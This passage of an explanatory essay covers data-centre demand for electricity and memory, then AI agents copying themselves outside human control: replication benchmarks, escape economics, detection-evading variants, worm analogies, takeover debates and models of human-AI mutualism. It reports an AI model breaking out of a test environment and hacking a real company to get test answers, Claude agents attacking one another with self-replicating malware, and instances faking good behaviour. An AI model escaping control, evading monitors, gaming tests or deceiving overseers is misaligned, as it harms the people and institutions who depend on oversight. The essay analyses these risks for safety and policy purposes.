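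High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Micron. If a factory making only ordinary DRAM switched 20% of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory for AI, its output of ordinary DRAM would fall by 20%, but the memory it made for AI would equal only about 7% of its former output. Its total output in bits would fall by about 13%, even though it processed as many wafers as before.

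In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for up to 900,000 wafers a month, then about 40% of the world's DRAM output. This was more an ambition than an order, but other AI companies were also buying heavily. In December, Micron said it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. The research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would almost double in the first quarter of 2026.

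Higher memory prices quickly reached shoppers. The 16-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer popular with schools and hobbyists, went from $120 to $205 in two steps between December 2025 and February 2026. Almost all of the $85 increase came from the cost of memory.

In February 2026 the research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13% that year and that the average price would rise by 14%, to $523. Cheap phones were the most exposed, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. If the forecast was right, people who could only afford a cheap phone were the most likely to go without a new one. Some of them would have kept an old phone for another year, which is a real loss but much less serious than losing food or water.

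Memory makers are building new factories, but these take years to finish, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. The shortage also limits AI. Partly because of such bottlenecks, the IEA considers data centres unlikely to use much more electricity before 2030 than it projects. If companies remove the bottlenecks, electricity use could exceed the projections after 2030, and competition for power would increase.

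### Making data centres pay their own costs

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from electricity price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring told Utility Dive that they can't keep this promise under PJM's present rules, because a single auction sets one price for everyone. He wants data centres to bring their own power stations or buy capacity in a separate auction.

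Under the plan described by Monitoring Analytics (2026), the main auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30 would count only ordinary demand and data centres already running on 1 June 2026. New data centres would sign 15-year contracts that pay for new power stations. If a company later abandoned its project, the company rather than households would pay for the unneeded capacity. In the small-grid example, the data centre would pay $200 a megawatt for its 5 MW and everyone else would still pay $60.

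PJM has chosen a more limited plan, a one-time purchase to fill the gap left by the July auction. It would charge the cost to the areas where large new users are driving up demand. PJM (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator, largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months to settle certain details. PJM now hopes to start on 1 March 2027. Utilities have meanwhile lowered their forecasts so much that PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW, according to analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The shortage that had raised prices for everyone was therefore partly the result of forecasts that were too high.

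*PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the capacity auction due in December 2026 until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They argued that holding the auction on time could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

A different approach is to connect data centres quickly but cut their supply first when power runs short. Most backup generators and batteries can cover a few hours, and a company can postpone some computing. FERC rejected most of PJM's version in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, grid operators sent FERC new proposals on flexible demand and on data centres that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid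 operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

States have moved faster. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule requiring new data centres served by AEP Ohio, a large utility, to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Connection requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the dropped projects were probably speculative, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. Virginia's regulator approved similar minimum payments, starting in 2027, for very large customers of Dominion, the state's biggest utility.

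These rules deal with the cost of serving data centres. They do less to limit the prices of natural gas and turbines, which data centres can still bid up everywhere at once.

### A species competing with its host?

People make the decisions in these markets. Executives order the chips, investors lend the money, and county officials issue the permits. Most of the computing serves human customers. A household that loses out to a data centre is losing to other people's demand for software, just as it might lose out to an aluminium smelter or a golf course. None of the figures for electricity, water or memory is evidence that an AI system is acquiring resources for itself.

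People also sometimes stop data centres through public opposition or legal challenges, neither of which could have kept grey squirrels out of Norfolk. Utility Dive cites a credit rating agency's warning that opponents have forced the cancellation of some major projects and that states are considering moratoriums. In August 2025 a judge struck down the approval for a 2,100-acre data centre development beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia, because the county had not given proper public notice. The developers appealed.

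Korecki and Carissimo (2026), in *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, treat the data centre as a kind of organism. Its wall works like a cell membrane, and it keeps its temperature between about 18°C and 27°C, as an animal regulates its own. Technicians replace its worn-out parts as a body replaces cells. It competes with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with people and other animals for water and energy. They cite Virginia's cornfields giving way to "datafields". They leave open whether the data centre is a parasite on humanity or a symbiont that gives as much as it takes, because that depends on how useful people find the computing.

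They concede that, for now, a data centre "cannot reproduce itself without intercession of humanity". This greatly weakens the comparison with a parasite, which doesn't need its host's permission to grow, because people decide whether to build data centres and can scale them back when forecasts change. The resemblance to an animal's body adds little support, since a refrigerated warehouse also has walls, regulates its temperature and needs new parts.

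The account of selection is more persuasive. A data centre survives if its computing earns more than it costs, and companies copy whichever designs earn the most. Nobody has to intend the total electricity use that results. Each company may build because its rivals are building, and each county may accept a data centre because the next county would otherwise take the tax revenue. No single person or company can stop the overall growth. People can stop it together, but that takes laws that are slow to pass and easy to challenge, as PJM's year of filings shows.

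Human customers can still check this process, because data centres lose their income and close if people stop paying for AI. That check would be weaker if AI-run companies became the main customers and bought computing from one another with money they had earned. A fall in human demand might then free very little electricity for households.

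## AI agents copying themselves outside human control

Autonomous replication means AI agents copying themselves onto new machines and keeping the copies running without help. It is the closest AI equivalent to a plant that escapes from a garden and seeds itself in the woods. A company builds a data centre because it expects customers and can close it when they leave, but AI agents that replicated this way would not need anyone's approval to spread. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called this scenario "rogue replication" in 2024.

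Escaped agents would still need the power stations and networks that people run, much as rats live on grain that farmers store.

### What an escaped agent would have to do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) split self-copying into parts to test separately. Its *RepliBench* (2025) covers obtaining resources, getting a model's weights away from their owner, installing them on new computers, and staying on those computers for a long time. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model learns in training and needs in order to run.

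Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers, so a human or AI would have to steal them to copy the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agent running on one would not need to steal its own weights to copy itself.

The agent then needs money to rent computers, or it has to break into somebody else's. It could earn money by selling software or writing, or steal it through fraud. Renting chips from a cloud company requires an account, a means of payment and often proof of identity, which is hard for an AI agent to provide. Breaking into computers avoids the rent, but their owners may notice.

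For the copying to continue, each copy must also survive long enough to set up another one. Before then, a cloud company may suspend its account, a bank may freeze its money, or an owner may wipe the machine.

To copy itself to a new computer, an AI agent must succeed at several steps in a row, so its overall chance of success can be poor even when its chance at each step is fairly good. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test of an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in 53% of those cases, and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits, using some ready-made tools for the last step. Its chance of completing all three steps was therefore 0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88, or about 37%.

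### When the copies multiply and when they die out

An escaped population that pays its own way grows only if the average copy funds more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. Let v be what a copy earns in a day, c the daily cost of its computing, S the cost of setting up a successor, and L the number of days the copy lasts. Then:

successors per copy = L(v − c)/S

As an invented example, suppose a copy earns $60 a day, pays $48 a day to rent one chip, and needs $240 to set up a successor. It saves $12 a day, so it can pay for a successor after 20 days.

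| Average days before shutdown | Successors per copy | 100 copies become, after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | almost certainly none |
| 20 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 25 | 1.25 | about 930 |
| 30 | 1.5 | about 5,800 |

In this example, defenders could shrink the population by bringing the average lifetime of a copy below 20 days, even if they were slow to find some copies. If stricter identity checks raised the cost of a new copy to $400, a copy that lasted 30 days would leave 0.9 successors instead of 1.5, and the population would also shrink. Stolen computing would speed up growth because the same copy, with no rent to pay, could fund a successor every four days.

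The number of successors each copy leaves depends on how many attempts it gets before shutdown, as well as on the success rate measured in a laboratory. An agent that succeeds in 6% of its attempts leaves 1.2 successors on average if it gets 20 attempts, while one that succeeds in 81% leaves 0.81 if defenders always catch it after the first attempt.

Growth would slow as the copies competed with one another for the same income. As a rough estimate, if escaped agents took $1.66 billion a year, a tenth of the $16.6 billion in internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024, and spent it all on renting chips at $2 an hour, they could run about 95,000 chips. With cooling, these would use a little over 1 TWh of electricity a year, about 0.2% of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

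A population of that size would hardly compete with people for energy. But its victims would lose $1.7 billion a year, so it could do serious harm while using few physical resources. To take a noticeable share of the world's electricity, escaped agents would have to earn or seize far more than this, or persuade people to build power stations and chip factories for them.

### What the tests have measured

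AISI tested five leading models on RepliBench's 86 tasks and concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication at the time. The models could start up rented computers, write programs that spread themselves, and get model weights past simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. But success rates across AISI's self-replication tests rose quickly, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

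Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then tested the whole cycle in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Agents had to break into a machine, install a set of weights there along with their own instructions and supporting software, and start the copy running. The new copy could then attack the next machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and the later Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

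In these tests, Claude and GPT installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. When Qwen models tried to copy their own weights, a large version succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts and a smaller one in 33%. The 81% is still worrying, because an agent that can install another model could presumably install itself if it had its own weights.

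According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them target systems with deliberate security flaws. The outside experts it quotes worry more about criminals using such agents than about agents escaping by themselves. They also say that copying a large model is easy to notice. One set of weights in the study was about 119 gigabytes, which would take under two minutes to send over a fast data-centre connection but 13 hours over a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second. A company watching its network might well notice the transfer.

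Smaller models would be easier to move and could run on weaker hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic in October, tested whether small models could spread across household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a job that needed a million tokens would take about a month.

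In another experiment by Zhou and Freeman, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 carried out the full copying cycle on a closed network of eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials. But the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it worked from a separate server and did not install itself on them. The devices also required no login, and the researchers call the result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world.

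The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, saw "no self-replication" in these experiments, and no hacking or agency. He is largely right about this trial, but Zhou and Freeman's warning is about future models. They roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Small models might be able to copy their own weights soon after. A population of these models could double in days, and it would have no central server to switch off.

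Nobody has yet reported a self-sustaining population of escaped AI agents. Tests show that models can perform the main steps of copying themselves under favourable conditions, and the models are improving fast. But whether a copy spreads depends on how many successors it would leave while banks, cloud companies and security teams were trying to stop it, and the tests don't estimate that number.

### Domesticated and feral AI

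In their April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In breeder scenarios, people decide which systems to copy. In ecosystem scenarios, systems copy themselves, and those that spread best become common. Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection can hold in both cases, which differ in who controls reproduction. Human Progress applies this test to animals too, and classes house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam freely.

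Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* uses the Darwin Gödel Machine as its main example of an AI system that seems to be starting to reproduce outside human control. The machine's coding agents produce new versions of themselves, and some of these produce further versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such systems are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because whether a new version reproduces depends largely on its score on programming tests that people chose. He contrasts the machine with Tierra, a sealed-off simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses which programs survive in Tierra, and parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites.

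SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment that is harder to classify. Researchers gave three instances of one Claude model the job of rewriting the same shared program, each in a different language. None of the agents knew about the others. Over four hours, each concluded that the others were blocking it on purpose, and the agents used self-replicating malware against one another. This was interference competition, even though the agents had been trained to be helpful. It was not autonomous replication, because the malware didn't contain copies of Claude.

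#### Does breeding keep AI under control?

Farmers have bred animals for milk or wool, which doesn't help them escape, but developers select AI systems for intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect this to make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

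Chess programs are good evidence that skill alone doesn't produce a drive to escape. That evidence doesn't extend well to agents that can write software and use the internet, because they already have many of the skills needed to copy themselves if somebody tells them to. Boudry finds it plausible that AI will at some point go feral, either by accident or because a malicious person releases it.

This disagreement is sharper over open-weight models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that when anyone can copy and alter a model, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that breeding by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers created the medieval varieties of wheat without a central plan, and people with different tastes have bred dogs in so many directions that no single type took over. By the same reasoning, a criminal who adapts a model for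 fraud is also breeding it.

Boudry is right that having many owners doesn't make selection blind, but it does create more chances of escape. Most of Hawaii's garden plants stayed in gardens, but the few that spread caused trouble. Domesticated animals can also be harmful after they escape. The United States has more than six million feral pigs, descended from farm pigs and from wild boar that people released for hunting.

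#### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry sent a shorter version of his argument to *PNAS*, which had published the original paper, and Müller and colleagues replied in July. They objected that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a million runs by customers would produce about ten cases.

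In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected for behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That worked for dogs partly because mistakes were small and local. A dangerous dog could bite a few people before its owner got rid of it, and its puppies took months to arrive. A software company, however, may start a million copies of a new model before anyone sees a rare failure.

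They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that an AI system that can deceive people could use deception to gain other abilities, such as making varied copies of itself. Boudry replies that deception in the biological sense has to benefit the deceiver's survival or reproduction, and that a language model's future doesn't depend on fooling a user. If anything, a model that developers catch deceiving people is more likely to be retrained. This holds while developers are in charge and can spot the deception, but it would fail for an escaped agent that had to deceive a bank to pay for its servers.

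Müller and colleagues cite the Palisade study for "unauthorized self-copying" as evidence that the threat is close, but this overstates the result because the Palisade researchers had asked for the copying. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which, they say, AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to. Boudry's timescale may still be too long. He expects selfish drives to need a vast number of generations of blind selection, but the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems could pass on what they learn and redesign their successors without waiting for random mutations. An agent could also spread under a human's instruction before it had evolved any drives.

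Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm. Boudry distrusts this principle because caution can also cause deaths. His example is the AstraZeneca vaccine, which Denmark and other countries suspended over blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But like Müller and colleagues, he wants to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild.

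The larger disagreement is over how far control should go. Society would lose little from a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because few honest businesses need such agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete", which seems hard to reconcile with open-weight models. People use these models for research and to avoid depending on a few large companies, so Boudry's point about lost benefits is much stronger against this proposal than against the ban.

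### How imperfect control could breed resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect control on reproduction will favour the systems best able to escape it. Antibiotics have favoured resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry agrees that this selection would make feral AI very hard to eradicate.

Suppose there are 10,000 escaped agents, and 100 of them have a trait that hides them from a new detection program. Each month the program removes 90% of the others, and the survivors then double in number.

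| Month | Detectable agents | Hidden agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,980 | 200 | 2,180 |
| 2 | 396 | 400 | 796 |
| 3 | 79 | 800 | 879 |
| 5 | 3 | 3,200 | 3,203 |
| 7 | 0 | 12,800 | 12,800 |

For two months the programme appears to work, with the number of agents down by 92%. By the seventh month there are more agents than at the start, and nearly all of them are hidden. If defenders had introduced a second method in the first month, and it removed 90% of the hidden agents too, the hidden agents and the rest would each have shrunk by 80% a month. It is therefore better to combine methods early than to rely on one until it fails.

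Resistance can only spread this way if the agents differ. A thousand exact copies of one program, with the same instructions, would tend to have the same weak point, and defenders who found it could remove nearly all of them. Software can copy itself almost perfectly, without the mutations that bacteria can't avoid. But an agent that rewrote its own instructions or trained its successors would introduce variation.

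### Computer worms and the rapid route to takeover

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. Some already change their own code to avoid detection. Hackers and defenders have fought for decades without either side winning for good. He expects the fight against feral AI to go the same way, with well-behaved AI systems hunting down the escaped ones.

Two old computer worms show how self-copying software has fared against human defences. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the roughly 75,000 it could infect. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers, and hundreds of thousands still carried it several years later. Microsoft had released a fix before each worm appeared, but many owners hadn't installed it. Both worms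 did expensive damage, but society kept functioning.

A 119-gigabyte set of weights is about 300 million times larger than Slammer, which was 376 bytes long, so an AI worm would be slower and easier to see. It would also be more flexible. Slammer could exploit only one flaw, and fixing that flaw stopped it, but Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator could work out unfamiliar devices for itself. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, one of the experts quoted by Live Science, calls the Palisade agent "a worm with a planner attached". Defenders have recovered after losing many machines to past worms, but that is less reassuring when the opponent can plan around the repair.

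Boudry thinks escaped AI could threaten humanity's existence only through a very fast takeoff. In that scenario, an AI with a small advantage in attack uses each improvement to itself to make the next, until it is so far ahead that nobody can respond in time. He finds this implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely eat all their prey.

That generalisation holds best for species that have lived together for a long time. It fails much more often when people bring a predator to a new place. The brown tree snake eliminated most of Guam's forest birds without a takeoff, even though the birds had decades to respond. Boudry concedes that early humans drove large animals extinct, but he treats this as an exception because those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. This is a fair reply if the domesticated systems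 are at least as capable as the feral ones and keep working for people.

A better argument for Boudry's view is that escaped agents would be short of compute. The 95,000 chips in the earlier estimate are a small fraction of the millions that AI companies run. Escaped agents would have to train their successors on chips they could rent or steal, while the companies trained newer models in purpose-built data centres and could lend those models to defenders. A runaway lead seems much more likely to start with an unreleased model inside a leading company, with access to the company's own chips, than with an escaped agent running on a household device such as a television.

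Even so, an escape could matter without leading to a sudden takeover. Escaped agents might persist like Conficker, as a permanent expense that makes banking and communication less reliable. They might also work for a government or criminal group that protected them and paid their bills, which would remove the limit on their compute. Neither outcome is human extinction, so Boudry's claim is strongest if "existential" means killing everyone and weaker if it includes a lasting loss of control that people accept gradually.

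### Keeping escapes rare and finding them early

Most biosecurity aims to reduce propagule pressure by stopping arrivals. Preventing escapes should help with AI too, even when defenders remove each escaped group faster than it can replace itself. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, shows mathematically that every escaped lineage can die out under these conditions while total numbers keep growing, if new escapes come from an expanding authorised population. If each escaped copy leaves 0.8 successors and 50 new copies escape in each generation, the total settles at 50/(1 − 0.8), or 250. Doubling the number of escapes doubles that total.

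Companies have some early data on how often agents get out of their test environments. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of one and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to its test. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had reached real systems. Nobody reported that any of these models had copied itself. The models were doing hacking exercises, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

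The delay in detection is more worrying than the rate. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and the company found it in July. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic had by then contacted two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything. In one case, the made-up company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. A population of agents that doubled every week would grow about 8,000-fold in three months if it found enough machines. Most of that growth could happen before anyone first counted the agents, as with the water fleas in Lake Mendota.

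Removal also gets harder with time. In 2002 Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn reviewed attempts to eradicate weeds in California and found that they became less likely to succeed, and much more expensive, as the infested area grew. For software, the number and variety of machines matter more than area. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that shutting down one infected computer achieves little if the agent has working copies elsewhere.

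Defenders of computers have an advantage over trappers, who must visit each wood, because a software company can send a fix to a hundred million machines overnight. But an unbranded TV box may never receive one, because its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business. Neglected devices like these could shelter AI agents, much as cliffs and poor soils shelter California's wildflowers, though in this case the refuge would protect the invader.

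Complete eradication would also require that nobody could start the population again. Thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model's weights, and any of them could release the model again, so there is no barrier like the sea that keeps grey squirrels off Anglesey. For such models, the realistic aim is to keep each outbreak small.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to act before the first outbreak. They argue that the line between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to a regulator who can't tell when a system is about to cross it. They propose assessing five properties:

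1. Whether the system can start new instances of itself.
2. Whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
3. Whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting its code or merging models.
4. What rewards some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or avoiding detection.
5. What it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Most of these properties are common and useful on their own. A customer-service agent may keep notes from one day to the next, and a coding agent may start helpers. Rana and Singh are concerned about the properties combining into a working cycle of copying, change and selection. They would require developers of high-impact agents to record each variant's ancestry, so that investigators could trace a harmful trait to its source and find other systems that inherited it.

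Rana and Singh also want firm conditions for release. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to sign each variant, be able to revoke it, and show in advance that they could shut it down. Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most are prohibitions, and none sets a numerical limit on risk. One possible measure is the number of further copies a copy would be expected to make before shutdown, which testers could estimate in a sealed network with realistic defences. A regulator might require that number to be well below one.

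Such rules would work best on large companies, which have customers and offices and can keep records. They would do less to stop someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its signature and lets it run uncontrolled. In that case, the useful controls are those that limit an escaped copy's access to what it needs next, such as rented chips, bank accounts and unprotected machines.

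## Two models of humans and AI as interacting populations

People have some power over an AI system that needs electricity, repairs or rented chips from them. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines' existence would depend on people. Two papers from November 2026 put his idea into mathematical form. One models natural selection among AI systems that people can rescue after a failure. The other models people and AI as two sides dividing a fixed stock of resources. Both examine whether mutualism between humans and AI could last once AI needed people less, and both conclude that AI's dependence on people would not by itself protect them for long.

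Tyler Cowen asked for explicit models like these in 2023. Their authors chose the numbers, so the results show what would follow from certain conditions, but not how likely those conditions are.

### Why helping people could help an AI system spread

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) counts AI in instances, each a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a group of instances that share inherited behaviour, such as a family of models trained in the same way. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into a human one.

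In each generation, an instance takes one of two actions. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on something useful for people, such as public-health work. "Aligned" here describes only what an instance does, whatever its goals. A lineage's aligned share, f, is the fraction of its instances that take the aligned action.

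Helping people looks like a losing strategy for an AI lineage, because a larger and healthier human population can support every lineage, but only the helpful ones use their resources to produce it. Lo and Zhao's solution depends on AI systems sometimes failing together. Instances in a lineage share model weights and infrastructure, so one shock, such as a power failure or a coordinated shutdown, can stop them all. An instance then leaves successors only if somebody restores it. If people prefer to restore the instances that helped them, helping makes an instance more likely to be restored.

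Suppose helping takes 10% of an instance's earnings and a shock comes once in 50 generations. People restore every instance that helped and no others, and AI cannot restore itself. The table compares lineages that start at the same size, scaled so that 100 is the size a lineage that never helps would reach after 49 calm generations.

| Aligned share | Size after 49 calm generations | Size after the shock |
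|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 61 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 37 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the shock wipes it out. The one that always helps loses nothing in the shock but is tiny by then. A lineage that helps 20% of the time ends up largest, even though no instance plans ahead or cares about people.

### The share that selection favours

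When people provide only restoration, with no rewards in normal times, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours this aligned share:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shock in each AI generation. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The ratio h is AI's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. If the formula gives less than 0, selection favours not helping, and if it gives more than 1, every instance helps.

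The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when shocks are common and helping takes few resources. The term containing 1 − s subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the term containing h subtracts the protection that AI can provide for itself.

If people target perfectly, s is 1 and the formula shrinks to f = p/c − (1 − p)h. With a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10:

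- If AI cannot restore itself, f = 0.02/0.10 = 0.20.
- If AI has a tenth of people's capacity, f = 0.20 − 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.10.
- If AI has more than about 0.204 of people's capacity, f = 0.

Selection would therefore stop favouring any help for people while AI still relied on them for most of its repairs. Poor targeting can also stop selection from favouring help. Even if AI couldn't restore itself at all, the model with these values would produce no aligned behaviour unless s were above about 0.86.

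The figure of 0.20 depends heavily on the shock probability, which nobody has measured. If shocks came once in 1,000 generations instead of once in 50, the share would fall to 0.01. Making AI more reliable, which its customers want, would weaken its incentive to help people.

The formula also requires instances in a lineage to act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of one model may behave much more alike. Lo and Zhao show that if all instances in a lineage always acted the same way, selection would favour either full help or none. With the same numbers and perfect targeting, selection would favour no help once AI had more than about 0.6% of people's capacity for restoration.

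Rewards in normal times have the opposite effect. If people give the instances they favour a bonus worth a fraction B of normal earnings, selection favours full alignment whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. A 10% bonus is enough to cover a 10% cost if targeting is perfect, but at 75% accuracy the bonus has to be 20%. A model with such rewards seems closer to the present situation, in which AI companies depend on payments from customers and investors, than one in which people only make repairs. But customers pay for what they want, so their payments can reward an AI system that pleases its users while harming everyone else.

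### How AI could lose its reason to help

A lineage could invest in its own backups and repair machines. In the example with perfect targeting, an instance spends a tenth of its earnings on helping people, who provide restoration in return. If spending that tenth on backups provided more restoration, selection would replace all the help with backups. In Lo and Zhao's model, this switch is abrupt, so a long record of helpful behaviour would give little warning of it.

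The number of AI instances could also grow faster than the number of people who repair them, even without new technology. If the instances doubled while human repair crews stayed the same size, each would get half as much human help on average. In the example, h would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and the aligned share would fall from about 0.10 to 0.004.

People might also stop directing their help to the AI systems that behave well. Checking which ones do takes effort, and people who never check enjoy the same benefits. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as an inherited human trait, which selection removes if its benefits are fully shared. This is one of the less convincing parts of the paper, because a government can hire inspectors far faster than human traits evolve. But the free-rider problem is real. For example, a company might pay for thorough audits of its AI systems while its competitors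 avoid the expense.

For now, people can also decide directly which AI systems get copied. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that cuts the number of successors of any instance that people judge to be self-directed. In their example, people misjudge one instance in ten. Helping reduces an instance's successors by 10%, faking good behaviour by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Genuinely helpful instances leave the most successors only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Openly self-directed instances do better if the penalty is lower, and instances that fake good behaviour do better if it is higher, because helpful instances are sometimes penalised by mistake. More accurate checks would widen the range, so they may help more than a harsher penalty.

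AI systems may not keep behaving well once people stop enforcing good behaviour. If people stopped distinguishing between instances, and helping reduced a lineage's reproduction by 5% per generation, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one would fall to about 8% of its starting value within 50 AI generations.

### Some help may not be enough

Lo and Zhao describe the growth of the human population with a second equation. In simplified notation:

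human growth rate = g + E[fb − (1 − f)d]

Here g is the human growth rate without AI, and E is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more numerous relative to them. The benefit of aligned activity is b, and the harm from self-directed activity is d. If exposure can rise without limit, g eventually makes no difference, and the human population keeps growing only if f, the aligned share of AI activity, is above d/(b + d).

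If self-directed activity does as much harm as aligned activity does good, the aligned share must exceed 0.5 for people to benefit overall. The share of 0.20 in the earlier example is enough only if the harm is less than a quarter of the benefit. Selection could therefore preserve some help for people while AI's other activity still caused the human population to shrink.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from assumed ranges to see how often selection would favour enough help without rewards or self-repair. It did in 2.4% of them. Moving four of the ranges in people's favour at once raised the figure to 99.7%, while keeping the original ranges and adding a bonus worth 20% of earnings raised it to 36.4%. These results mainly show how much the answer depends on the ranges, so the 2.4% is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

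#### A race that either side can win

In another set of simulations, people's capacity to restore AI rises with their numbers. A larger population gives AI more reason to help people, and that help lets the population grow further. The feedback can also work in reverse, with a smaller population giving AI less reason to help.

Lo and Zhao started 1,000 simulations from the same state. AI could partly restore itself, people targeted their help with 98% accuracy, and the aligned share needed for human survival was 0.32. The share began below that, but AI was still scarce enough for the human population to grow. In 52% of the runs, the share reached 0.32 within ten human generations, before AI became abundant enough to push people into decline.

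The runs differed only in when the shocks happened, and early AI failures helped people by giving them more time before AI multiplied. In one run, five shocks held AI back during the first human generation, the aligned share passed 0.32 in the fourth, and the human population kept growing. In another, only one shock came in the first generation, so AI multiplied sooner, the human population began to decline, and the aligned share fell to zero.

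The simulations assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao estimate that this adjustment could take 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones. That is longer than the ten-generation race, so an AI population might keep its original behaviour, good or bad, throughout. The 52% is more useful as a sign that luck could matter than as a probability.

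#### Why a fully dependent AI can't eliminate people

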